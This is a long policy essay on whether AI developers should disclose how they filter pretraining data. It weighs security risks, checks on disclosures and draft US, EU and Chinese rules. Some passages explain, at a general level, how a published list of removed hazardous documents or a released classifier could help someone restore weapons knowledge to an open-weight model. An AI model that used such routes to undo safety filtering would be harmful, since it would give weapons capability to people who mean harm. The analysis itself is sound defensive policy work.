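Publishing what a hazard filter removed could do harm even if nobody tried to evade the filter. Someone who wanted to make a pathogen more dangerous would get a list of relevant documents, and someone retraining an open-weight model would know what to put back. The second danger is smaller for closed models, which outsiders can't freely retrain, but a person could still read the listed documents without using a model.

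O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their biology filter removed, "in an abundance of caution". They published most other details, including their filtering code, removal rates, the classifier's cut-off, the instructions for building the blocklist and a random sample of 100 of its terms. They say they could be fairly open because they had filtered out a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

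Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who were trying to remove real weapons material, disclosed less. They described their classifiers, the cut-off they chose (0.939), and a list they had compiled of hazardous names and terms. They also reported that they had read samples of the flagged documents and found the kind of material they meant to remove. They did not publish the list or the samples.

These examples show that developers can publish a hazard filter's method without publishing what it caught. Neither team released a list of real hazards, so the examples are not evidence that releasing one would be safe.

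An exact list of hazardous sources reveals something new even when the sources are already public. The papers in the biology collection that O'Brien and colleagues used came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, but choosing them took expertise. The collection's creators share it only with researchers who apply for access, and haven't released the blocklist they used to assemble it.

Finding suitable text is probably the main obstacle to restoring a filtered model's knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues expect truly hazardous text to be harder to collect than the text they used as a stand-in. A developer that published an exact list of the text it filtered out would give away the results of that work. The size of the risk is uncertain because researchers don't yet know how the effort put into collecting such text relates to the text's effect on a model.

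The danger also increases with the filter's accuracy, because a more accurate filter would produce a shorter list with fewer irrelevant documents. In one test, more than half of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist flagged were about other subjects, so a person using its results would still have a lot of sorting to do.

Withholding the list may not be enough if outsiders can reconstruct it. In *Is there a safe version of the common crawl?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a user asks for a copy of Common Crawl with the dangerous parts removed or labelled. Such a copy would help a small developer that couldn't afford to build its own hazard filter. But labels would identify the dangerous pages, and if the pages were removed, anyone could find them by comparing the copy with the public original. Releasing an accurate hazard classifier creates a similar problem.

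By contrast, a developer reveals very little by writing that it removed virology papers, because anyone who can use the model can look for the gap by asking it virology questions. An overall removal rate doesn't identify any particular document. Rates for very narrow categories are riskier, because a table of rates for individual laboratory techniques could show readers which ones the developer considered most dangerous.

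### Help for foreign competitors

A filtering recipe that a developer published for readers in California or Europe would also be available in China. This objection covers much the same details as the trade-secret objection, but it concerns a national interest as well as a company's profits.

US officials have accused Chinese companies of copying American AI. Axios reported one such accusation in April 2026 (*U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns form "the core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop.

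These accusations are weak evidence against disclosing filters. A company can collect a model's outputs without knowing how the developer filtered its pretraining data. If the agencies are right, Chinese companies are already getting much of what they want from the finished models.

A good filter could still help foreign companies, because companies that distil another model usually start by pretraining their own. According to Axios, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. If distillation becomes less useful, foreign companies will have more reason to want American training methods. Axios also noted that US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The case suggests that such companies value internal methods, and that secrecy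 doesn't guarantee a method stays in the country.

Chinese developers can already download the public filters, so disclosure would help them only where a private filter is better than the public ones. Disclosure rules would also cover foreign developers that sell in the same market. DeepSeek, for example, has published a training-data summary under the EU's law, so a requirement to describe filters would give American companies information about Chinese methods.

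For hazard filters, security concerns favor disclosure. A government worried about biological weapons should want foreign developers to adopt effective filters, especially those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download. It would therefore have good reason to encourage American companies to publish their filtering methods, though not their lists of hazardous documents.

### Which details the public could safely have

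Restricting a disclosure to regulators reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. When the US government proposed making developers report on their advanced models, SIIA (2024) pointed to recent breaches of government-held information. It recommended an isolated system with strict access controls, and warned against emailing sensitive details, even in encrypted attachments. A regulator that held every large developer's list of hazardous documents would be an attractive target for attackers. Having officials inspect the lists on the developers' own computers would be safer.

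Some companies already favour different levels of disclosure. BSA (2025), which represents software companies, recommended a "tiered approach" for a proposed US standard on documenting datasets and models.

The table sorts what a public disclosure might contain using only the security arguments, so a detail marked "no objection" could still be a trade secret or contain personal information. "Hazardous" here means real weapons material, not a harmless stand-in.

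| Detail | Filters for hazardous or illegal material | Other filters |
|---|---|---|
| Existence, purpose and general method | No objection | No objection |
| Overall removal rate | No objection | No objection |
| Removal rates by subject or group | No objection for broad subjects; doubtful for narrow ones | No objection |
| Overall test scores with and without the filter | No objection | No objection |
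| Cut-off, if the classifier is private | No objection | No objection |
| Cut-off, if the classifier is public | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Classifier | Ruled out | Doubtful |
| Full blocklist | Ruled out | Doubtful |
| Samples of removed pages | Ruled out | No objection |
| Full list of removed pages or their sources | Ruled out | Doubtful |

Illegal material belongs with hazardous material because a published blocklist of websites hosting child sexual abuse images, for example, would serve as a directory.

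In doubtful cases, whether to disclose a filter depends on its purpose and on what is already public. A developer has good reason to withhold a classifier built to catch deliberately planted text. Withholding C4's blocklist of obscene words would achieve nothing, because the list was public before anyone used it to filter training data.

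## Whether a disclosure can be checked and used

A developer could publish every detail that is safe to publish and still mislead people, for example by writing that it removed virology papers when its filter had missed half of them. Even an accurate statement achieves little if no reader can act on it. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that laws on training data fall short in three ways: the required content doesn't fit the goal (a specification gap), nobody makes sure that developers comply and tell the truth (an enforcement gap), and accurate disclosures don't change what anyone does (an impact gap).

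### Whether the required content fits the goal

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures into levels by what the developer hands over. The right-hand column below applies their levels to the beekeeping forum.

| Level | What the developer provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | A description of the data and its processing | "We removed pages with low quality scores" |
| 1b | A description of where the data came from | "We took forum pages from Common Crawl" |
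| 2a | Yes-or-no answers about particular documents | "The mite thread is not in our training data" |
| 2b | Part of the data | A random sample of pages, which might include the thread |
| 2c | All of the data | Every page, so the beekeepers could search for the thread |

All five levels concern the data that a developer trained on. If the thread is missing from that data, the beekeepers can't tell, even with full access, whether a filter removed it or the crawler never found it. To find out, they would also need the raw collection or a record of what each filter removed.

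The public disclosures that California and the EU require are at level 1. Shen and colleagues think this is enough to learn what steps a developer took to improve its data. But an auditor would need a large random sample or the whole dataset to judge whether the data represents a particular group of people. A law meant to protect speakers of a dialect would therefore have to require more disclosure than AB 2013 does. It might also be wrong to focus on whether the data is representative. Shen and colleagues point out that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, since developers can reweight it.

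While drafting AB 2013, California legislators kept the law's goals but required less of the information needed to meet them. An Assembly committee wanted people to be able to make informed purchases, and the California Labor Federation wanted workers to know about biases in systems that might evaluate them. After industry groups objected, legislators changed the requirement from "a description" of the training data to "a high-level summary".

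### What happened with food labels

Shen and colleagues think the history of US food labels should worry supporters of AI disclosure, who often compare it to nutrition labelling. They cite figures collected by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling. In random samples from 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims.

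These figures are old, and the 48% covers only two vitamins, so it doesn't show that labels were equally wrong about calories or fat. The comparison also makes AI disclosures look easier to check than they are. Anyone can buy a carton of juice and have a laboratory measure its vitamin C, but buying access to a chatbot doesn't let them measure a filter's removal rate.

In another respect, AI regulators have an easier job. By December 2026 the AI Accountability Lab had found only 80 of the EU's public summaries, so a small team could read them all and investigate a few closely. The team would need to understand training data, and Shen and colleagues warn that government agencies employ few AI experts. The EU has at least assigned the work to a specialised office, whereas AB 2013 names no agency to do it.

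Competitors can challenge some food claims because US law lets companies sue rivals over deceptive descriptions. The juice company POM Wonderful, for example, sued Coca-Cola over its use of the word "pomegranate". An AI company would find such a suit harder to bring because it would need evidence about data that its rival keeps secret.

### What outsiders can learn from the model

Researchers have tried to determine from a finished model whether its developer trained it on a given document, a task called membership inference. Most tests rely on models predicting text they were trained on slightly better than other text. But models also predict simple or repetitive text well, so a test has to account for how easy the text is to predict.

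Tests for whether a document was in a model's training data are commonly judged by how often they score a document from that data higher than one from outside it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried existing tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that most barely beat guessing. One explanation is that training uses each document only a few times, among a vast number of others. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a method that needs much more computation, pretraining over 4,000 models for comparison. Under typical training conditions, it still ranked fewer than 70% of pairs correctly.

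Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, came close to testing whether outsiders could detect a quality filter. They studied Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2, whose main web pages had all scored at least 0.01811 on a quality classifier. They took 150 pages from just above this cut-off and 150 from just below it, then tried to tell from the model which were which. The tests averaged 56%, and the better ones 62%, which is too low for an outsider to find the cut-off this way, even though the pages above it typically appeared nine times in the training data.

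Filters also make these tests misleading, because the pages they remove differ from the pages they keep. Shi and colleagues had matched the two groups for quality, date and wording where they could. When they dropped the matching, the tests' scores changed by up to 42 percentage points, some rising and others falling. An auditor who compared kept and removed pages without matching them might therefore mistake a difference in writing for evidence about training.

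Tests on whole collections are more promising. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of training for the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. For each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they chose at random which one the model would see. They then compared the model with a nearly identical one that had seen neither document. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, their main test identified only 3.8% of the documents the model had seen once. But 13 pairs were enough to give an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. With a comparison model that outsiders could download, the same chance of detection required 87 pairs.

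A test like this could expose a false claim of filtering. If a developer said it had removed virology papers, an auditor might need fewer than a hundred of them to show that it had trained on such papers. The auditor would also need comparable papers that were certainly not in the training data, to use as a baseline. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 research papers that were not in the training data with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly indicated more than 99.9% of the time that the model had been trained on the papers. The auditor would also need the model's probabilities for each token, which developers of closed models may not provide. A negative result wouldn't prove that the developer had removed the papers.

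### What tokenizers reveal

Outsiders can learn more about the overall data mixture, because many developers publish their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers build a tokenizer by starting with single bytes, merging the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large sample of text into one token, and repeating this thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore contains information about the sample. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) works backwards from that order to infer the mixture of data in the sample.

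For example, suppose a sample contains only English and code. The pair "th" occurs 16 times per 1,000 characters of English and 4 times per 1,000 characters of code. A semicolon followed by a line break occurs 12 times per 1,000 characters of code and never in English. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, that pair must have been at least as common overall. Writing *e* for the share of English, this means that

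12(1 − *e*) ≥ 16*e* + 4(1 − *e*),

so English made up at most a third of the sample. Each further merge adds more limits of this kind, and Hayase and colleagues used a computer to find the proportions that fit them best.

Researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures of text. For mixtures of five languages, the estimates were typically off by about 0.02 percentage points. For mixtures of five kinds of source, such as books and web pages, they were off by about 1.3 points. Applied to commercial tokenizers, the method indicated that 39% of the training text for GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English and that 63% of the training text for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code.

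The sample used to build a tokenizer may differ from the model's training data. GPT-3 used GPT-2's tokenizer, and Meta copied the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists Gemini and DeepSeek among the models whose tokenizers were built from their own pretraining data, so the method should work better for those. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes another approach, which estimates the mixture from text that the model generates.

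Neither approach reveals what a filter removed. An outsider might discover dialect B's share of the final data, but not its share before filtering. Even the final share may be too hard to discover, because Hayase and colleagues tested languages and kinds of source, not dialects. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) calls their results "inherently coarse-grained".

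### What training records could prove

A developer could instead keep records that let someone else check its training run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes such a system. The developer first computes a hash of its dataset, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The hash determines the order in which the model is trained on the documents, which makes it very hard to substitute a different dataset later. The developer also saves copies of the model throughout training.

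A verifier who receives the data, code and saved copies of the model checks whether each copy is unusually good at predicting the documents it had supposedly just been trained on. If a stretch of training looks suspicious, the verifier can repeat it. The new checks add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any repeated stretches. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a model with 124 million parameters, so the method is unproven on leading models.

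The system could detect a developer that had skipped even 5% of the documents it claimed to have used in a stretch of training, but it could miss small amounts of undeclared data, which matter most when checking claims about filtering. A developer that claimed to have removed all virology papers and then trained on a few thousand of them might escape detection.

These records also start with the filtered dataset. To prove what a filter had removed, a developer would have to hash the raw collection too, then let the verifier run the filter on it and confirm that the surviving documents match those used in training. This would usually take far less computation than repeating the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests keeping the material secret by letting the verifier hold only the hashes and running the checks on a secure group of computers with no outside connection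 or permanent storage.

Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic method that could in principle let developers prove statements about their data without showing it to anyone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and a model, proves that training on one produced the other, and later answers auditors' questions about them. An auditor could ask how many training documents scored below a quality cut-off and receive a provably correct number.

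Such proofs are still far too slow for large models. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a small image-recognition model. At that speed, proving 23,852 steps, the number in the OLMo 2 training stage that Banaei and colleagues repeated, would take about eight months. Liang and colleagues instead prove only a finished model's score on text that the auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the model. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main calculations took 131 seconds. A developer could use this method to show that a secret model is bad at virology, but not that filtering was the cause.

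### What an inspector could check

An inspector with access to the developer's code and data could learn much more with ordinary methods. Shen and colleagues note that regulators can verify a developer's data processing by reading its source code. The code and settings would show the blocklists, the cut-offs and the order of the filters. The inspector could also run the quality classifier on texts by known authors, as Gururangan and colleagues did with school newspapers, and would not need to take away a copy of the classifier.

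The inspector could check a removal rate by running the filter on a random sample of raw pages. A sample of 1,000 would give the overall rate to within about three percentage points. If a dialect made up 0.1% of the pages, though, that sample would contain only about one page in the dialect, too few to estimate the dialect's removal rate. Measuring that rate to within five points would take about 400 pages in the dialect, which would require a random sample of roughly 400,000 pages.

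Sampling is also a poor way to prove that something is absent. If the inspector read 3,000 kept pages and found nothing about virology, the true share could still be as high as 0.1%, or about three million pages in a collection the size of Olmo 3's 3.15 billion web documents. The inspector would have to search the full dataset, and even that can miss paraphrased or translated text. Shen and colleagues raise this problem in discussing *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a US copyright case in which the court let the plaintiffs inspect training data.

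The inspector would still have to confirm that the developer used this code for this model. A company could present a filter it had never run, so the page counts and dates in its logs would need to match the final dataset. The raw pages may also no longer exist. Common Crawl's archive is public, but a developer with its own crawler might have deleted the pages it rejected, and it can't lawfully keep images of child sexual abuse for an inspector to count.

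### Why developers stay vague

A precise statement can become evidence against the developer that makes it. If OpenAI or xAI named which sites on the public piracy list it had kept in its training data, copyright holders would know where to look for their works. A developer that published the error rate of its personal-information filter would be admitting that some private details had stayed in the data, and one that published removal rates by dialect could give lawyers evidence of discrimination.

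Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally choose to break a disclosure law rather than risk a more serious copyright or privacy case. The difference in penalties is largest in California, where the fine for a disclosure violation is at most $2,500. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but this encourages precise disclosure only if a vague disclosure breaks the rules.

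Fear of lawsuits plausibly explains much of the silence. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* reports that companies and public-interest groups commonly cite the threat of litigation as a reason for sharing less about their data. Blankvoort and colleagues also blame commercial rivalry. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two motives apart, since a company worried about either would write the same short paragraph about its data.

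The incentive is weaker for filters unrelated to copyright or privacy. A developer takes little legal risk by disclosing that it removed duplicates or benchmark questions, and it might win credit for removing weapons material. It may also want to describe its copyright filter to show a court that it acted responsibly.

Developers can also protect themselves by disclosing too much. After a US law required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting was less risky for companies than leaving it out. An AI developer could similarly list every filter it might use. OpenAI's statement that its measures "may include" three methods already leaves readers unsure which ones it used.

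### Whether developers should have to give reasons

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that more detailed lists of a dataset's contents would not be enough without the developer's reasons for its choices, because those reasons determine whose writing the dataset includes and who bears the harm. Orr adds that creators build datasets by trial and error but later describe the process as a clean sequence of steps. Readers then have little to challenge, because they don't see that the creators could have chosen differently.

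Orr (2024) describes datasets as reflecting their creators' personal judgments and trade-offs under social, technical and organisational constraints. This view draws on interviews with 18 leading dataset creators, reported in *Building Better Datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024). C4's blocklist is an example. Its creators borrowed it from a search engine, and a list of C4's contents wouldn't reveal that.

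But Orr's criticism of documentation applies equally to a compulsory statement of reasons. A developer asked to justify that blocklist could write "to protect users from offensive content". That might be sincere, but it would omit how the team chose the list and whether anyone had considered the pages it would wrongly remove. The EU's documentation form suggests 200 words for explaining key design choices, which is plenty for a neat account that leaves such details out.

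A developer's reason for a filtering choice is more credible when a record made before the decision supports it. The FineWeb team, for example, published the comparison that led it to reject C4's punctuation rule. Anyone who disagreed could argue that the team should have measured something else, such as the effect on informal writing. An inspector could ask a company for a similar record, showing the alternatives it tried, the scores it compared and the dates of the tests. If the company had never tested for bias against dialects, the inspector would learn more from that omission than from any explanation written later.

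Even if a developer gives honest, dated reasons for using a filter, readers can't learn from them how the filter changed the model. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that a developer who removes toxic text to make a model less abusive may end up with one that is harder to correct. People can use the reasons to judge and contest the decision to filter, but they need removal rates and test results to predict its effects.

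### Who could act on a disclosure

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask what companies should publish, for whom, and which decisions it should inform. Designers of documentation often skip these questions. *From Reflection to Repair* (2026), a review of 59 papers on tools for documenting datasets, found that these tools tend to be too general and to reflect their creators' own needs.

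Ordinary consumers are the least likely to use a filtering disclosure. Shen and colleagues compare them to people taking out a US home loan, who face 50 disclosure forms and still struggle to understand the risks. The researchers recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profits who can explain them to others.

Downstream providers have the most direct use for the information. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) notes that documentation can help engineers understand a dataset's limitations and compliance teams decide whether a planned use is acceptable. If a company building an assistant for doctors learned that a model's filters had removed medical text, it could choose a different model or set aside money for adding such text. Shen and colleagues doubt that customers will find real alternatives, because most developers train on as much of the internet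 as they can. This objection is stronger against disclosing sources than against disclosing filters, since two developers can start with the same crawl and keep very different pages. But if every leading developer had removed the same medical text, switching models would not help, and the company could only plan for the missing text.

If a technical disclosure includes enough detail to run the filter, researchers could test it on dialects or subjects that the developer never considered and publish results that others can use.

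Rights holders mostly need information about their own work. A photographer who learns that a developer honours robots.txt files can block its crawler before the next collection, but would need level 2a access to find out whether existing pictures are in the data. The beekeepers could use the same access to find out that their thread was missing. They would have no right to have it restored, but they might rewrite it if they also learned that the filter discarded pages with fewer than five sentences.

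Regulators can do more with a disclosure than other readers can, because they can demand evidence for it. An official told that a developer has removed weapons material could ask for the filter's test results, have the model fine-tuned on the missing subject, and penalise the developer for a false answer. A vague statement gives the official less to investigate, since "we filter for safety" would be true whether the filter caught 98% of the relevant documents or 10%.

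## Forms a filtering requirement could take

A filtering requirement could be as light as publishing a few sentences on a website or as heavy as handing over the filters themselves. The table lists five options, from no duty to full release.

| Option | What the developer provides | Main cost | Who gains most | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | Whatever it chooses to volunteer | Outsiders have to test for gaps | Developers with good private filters | Tests miss some gaps |
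| Public statement | Each filter's purpose and type | A little writing | Companies that adapt the model | Too vague to predict much |
| Public report | The same, plus cut-offs and removal rates by language, topic and group | Sampling and labelling raw pages | Researchers; buyers who serve particular groups | Trade secrets; unreliable group labels |
| Confidential filing | A full record for a regulator or auditor, and a short public version | Expert staff and secure storage | Regulators | The public has to trust the recipient |
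| Full release | Classifiers, blocklists and samples of removed pages | Loss of secrets | Researchers and rivals | Trade secrets and security |

### No filtering duty

Leaders of the top AI companies met President Trump in late September 2026 and endorsed a plan that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The best argument for leaving filters out of the law is that buyers usually learn more from testing a model than from reading descriptions, though tests can miss knowledge that post-training has suppressed but not removed.

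The UK government hasn't decided whether to require any disclosure of training data. It said so in August 2026 in reply to Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a duty to disclose copyrighted works. Ministers are reviewing what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide. The reply doesn't mention filtering.

Several American proposals would require developers to disclose a lot about their training data but nothing about their filters, because the sponsors wrote them for copyright holders. The US Senate's *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (CLEAR Act, 2026) would make developers send the Copyright Office a notice that summarizes every registered work in a training dataset. The notice would be due at least 30 days before the developer releases the model or uses it commercially, and the office would publish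 it in an online database. A court could impose a penalty of at least $5,000 for each missing notice, up to $2.5 million a year.

Another federal bill, the TRAIN Act, would let copyright owners ask a court to subpoena a developer's training records, according to the Office of Senator Welch's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025). Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that the bill had not advanced beyond introduction by 3 August 2026.

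California's AB 412 got further. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) analyses the June 2026 version, under which a copyright owner could send a developer the registration numbers of particular works. The developer would then have 30 days to search its records, including for cropped or resized copies, and list any of those works it had used. If it failed to answer, the owner could sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per day of delay.

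The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called compliance with AB 412 practically impossible in an article that Techdirt also ran as *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026). It pointed out that the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works, and that a forum post may not show who owns it. It argued that large companies could hire lawyers to cope, while some small developers would give up.

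The June version addresses part of this criticism, because owners would identify their own works. But the EFF also noted that software companies can register code without revealing it, and the bill would not require an owner to send a copy in a form suitable for training. A developer might therefore have little to search with. The bill passed the Assembly by 45 votes to 16, but the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026) show that the committee held it back on 13 August 2026. The legislative session ended that month.

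AB 412 would have helped a photographer with registered pictures more than any account of a developer's filters would. It would not have helped the beekeepers, because they presumably never registered their thread and because developers would have had to list only the works they used, not those they filtered out.

### A public statement of each filter's purpose and type

One option is to require developers to describe each filter in a line or two, such as "We removed papers on making viruses more dangerous, using a blocklist and a classifier, to reduce the model's knowledge of the subject." A company adapting the model for doctors would then know where to look for gaps, while rivals would learn almost nothing they could copy.

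Developers could satisfy a loosely written rule with phrases like "safety filtering". Legislators could prevent this by requiring developers to state the purpose of each filter separately and name any subject it targets. The strictest reading of AB 2013 comes close to requiring this, but developers don't appear to follow that reading.

A federal bill could lead to something similar. The US House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, write disclosure rules for major models, including those with more than 10 million monthly users and those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Office of Representative Sara Jacobs (2026), who is one of the sponsors, cites the effects on people when models inform decisions about health care, loans, housing or policing.

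Under H.R. 8094, the FTC's rules would have to cover the sources, size and composition of the training data, and "data governance procedures". The bill doesn't mention filtering, so the FTC could decide whether these procedures include it. The House sent the bill to a committee on 26 March, the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* lists no later action.

### A public report with cut-offs and removal rates

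The best-known proposal at this level is *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024), a template by the non-profits Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation. Developers would describe how they chose what to include and remove, for example by giving the metrics behind a cut-off. They would also explain their motivations and how processing might have changed the data, such as by altering how well it represented different groups. The template doesn't include removal rates, so a developer could describe these changes without giving any figures.

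The European Commission adopted the blueprint's categories of data source, but Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) complains that the Commission replaced most of the detail on processing with "general descriptions". As a result, the group says, researchers studying gender bias can't find out whether a developer filtered its data for balance.

The specimen below shows what one entry in such a report might look like. The developer, the filter and all the figures are invented.

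| Field | Specimen entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Filter | Quality classifier for web pages, seventh of nine filters |
| Purpose | To keep clear, informative writing |
| Method | A private classifier trained on encyclopedia articles and highly rated answers |
| Cut-off | Pages scoring below 0.40 out of 1 |
| Overall removal rate | 62% (620 million of the 1,000 million pages that reached the filter) |
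| Removal rate by language | English, 60% of 700 million; German, 59% of 100 million; Romanian, 75% of 20 million; others, 70% of 180 million |
| Removal rate by topic | Health, 45%; law, 48%; hobbies, 74% |
| Removal rate by dialect | African American English, 78%, give or take 4 points |
| How the developer identified groups | Software for language and topic; native speakers confirmed 400 pages for the dialect |
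| Later adjustment | Surviving pages in the dialect used 1.5 times on average |
| The dialect's share of English pages | 0.10% before the filter; 0.055% after it; 0.08% in the final mixture |

A company planning a Romanian health service would see from the entry that this filter had kept only a quarter of the Romanian pages, compared with 40% of the English ones, and could test the model's Romanian before buying. The entry wouldn't show that the model was bad at Romanian. A researcher could see that the developer had compensated for only part of the dialect text that the filter removed.

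Most of these figures would take little work to produce, because the developer's software already counts pages and detects languages. The dialect figure would take more, because dialect classifiers make so many mistakes. At the error rates Deas and colleagues found, native speakers would have to check roughly 900 to 1,700 flagged pages to find 400 that are actually in the dialect. At a minute a page, that is 15 to 29 hours of work for one reader checking one dialect. A large company could easily do this, but the count would still miss any pages the classifier failed to flag.

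Open Future argues that companies should justify each claim of trade secrecy separately. Its *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) adds that nobody can reconstruct a dataset from a summary of it. That is a good answer to companies worried about revealing their data, but a rival may be more interested in how they filtered it, and the specimen's 62% removal rate would be a useful clue.

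A developer could withhold that clue by publishing ratios. It could report that the filter was 1.25 times as likely to remove a Romanian page as an English one, and 1.3 times as likely to remove a page in African American English as an average English page. Readers would see the skew but not the overall rate, so they would lose some useful information. A ratio of 1.25 could mean that the filter removed 75% of Romanian pages and 60% of English ones, or 10% and 8%.

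### A confidential filing with a short public version

A full filing would contain the filter code, the classifiers and their training examples, page counts at each step and the results of any tests. The EU's confidential documentation is a much shorter version of this. The main benefit of a full filing is that an official or auditor could check the public version against the evidence, though the main difficulty is finding people who can do so.

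A filtering law could assign some of the checks to private auditors. California passed two laws in 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, that create a state-recognised system for auditing AI, including independent verification organisations. WilmerHale notes that Connecticut and Virginia already had similar laws. To check filtering, these organisations would need access to the raw pages as well as the finished model.

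The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would also divide information between the public and the FTC. Developers could redact details to protect security or to comply with another federal law, but would have to briefly explain each redaction. The bill doesn't list trade secrets as a reason to redact, so a company with a valuable private filter would probably want them added.

Developers in China already have to filter their data to the state's requirements and show officials that they have done so. The country's cybersecurity standards committee set out the details in a February 2024 technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a developer samples each source before collecting from it and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content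 is illegal or "unhealthy". The developer then filters the collected data with keywords, classifiers and human checks. Finally, staff inspect at least 4,000 random items, and at least 98% must pass.

The list of prohibited content in China's rules begins with incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Developers of services offered to the public that could influence opinion must assess their own compliance and file the results with the authorities before launch. The rules show that a government can set numerical standards for filtering and require developers to document compliance. They also show that a confidential filing protects the public only if the officials who read it want to protect the public.

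### Release of classifiers, blocklists and samples

Releasing filters would take developers less staff time than reporting on every group, because outsiders would do the measuring. None of the American bills described here would require developers to release their filters. A general rule would force companies to give away their most valuable filters and would expose hazardous material, so legislators would need exceptions for both. With those exceptions, the rule would mainly cover filters that are already public or that developers have little reason to hide, such as a list of obscene words. A narrower rule for blocklists of ordinary websites might still be worthwhile, because website owners have an obvious interest in knowing that their sites are listed.

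### Federal bills that could override state laws

Congress could override California's rules before anyone strengthens them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports at the largest developers. The bill aims to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft under negotiation in the Senate would also override state AI laws.

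These proposals focus on safety, so a law based on them could override AB 2013 without replacing it with another training-data rule. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, by contrast, has no clause overriding state laws.

These bills will lapse if Congress hasn't passed them by early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between state laws to persist but thinks the election could lead to a federal standard.

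### Where the interested parties stand

Rights holders want to know which works developers used. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents them, sees "an urgent need for transparency". Snell & Wilmer's *Legislation Watch for AI Developers and Registered Copyright Owners* (2026) lists the Authors Guild and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA among the CLEAR Act's supporters. Their best reason is that, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee concluded, an artist can currently find out whether a developer used a particular work only by suing, which many artists can't afford. Rights holders care about filters mainly when the filters enforce opt-outs.

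Researchers who study training data have more use for the filters themselves, because they can't test a filter that its developer has neither documented nor released. This is a strong argument for releasing classifiers, or at least letting researchers run texts through them.

Civil-society groups disagree. Open Future and Mozilla want detailed public reports because filtering can change what a model learns as much as the choice of sources can. The EFF, Creative Commons and Public Knowledge opposed AB 412. The EFF's best argument is that large companies can absorb compliance costs that would stop a volunteer, and this applies to filtering reports too. But developers could report on their own filters more easily than they could search for other people's copyrights, and a law could exempt small developers.

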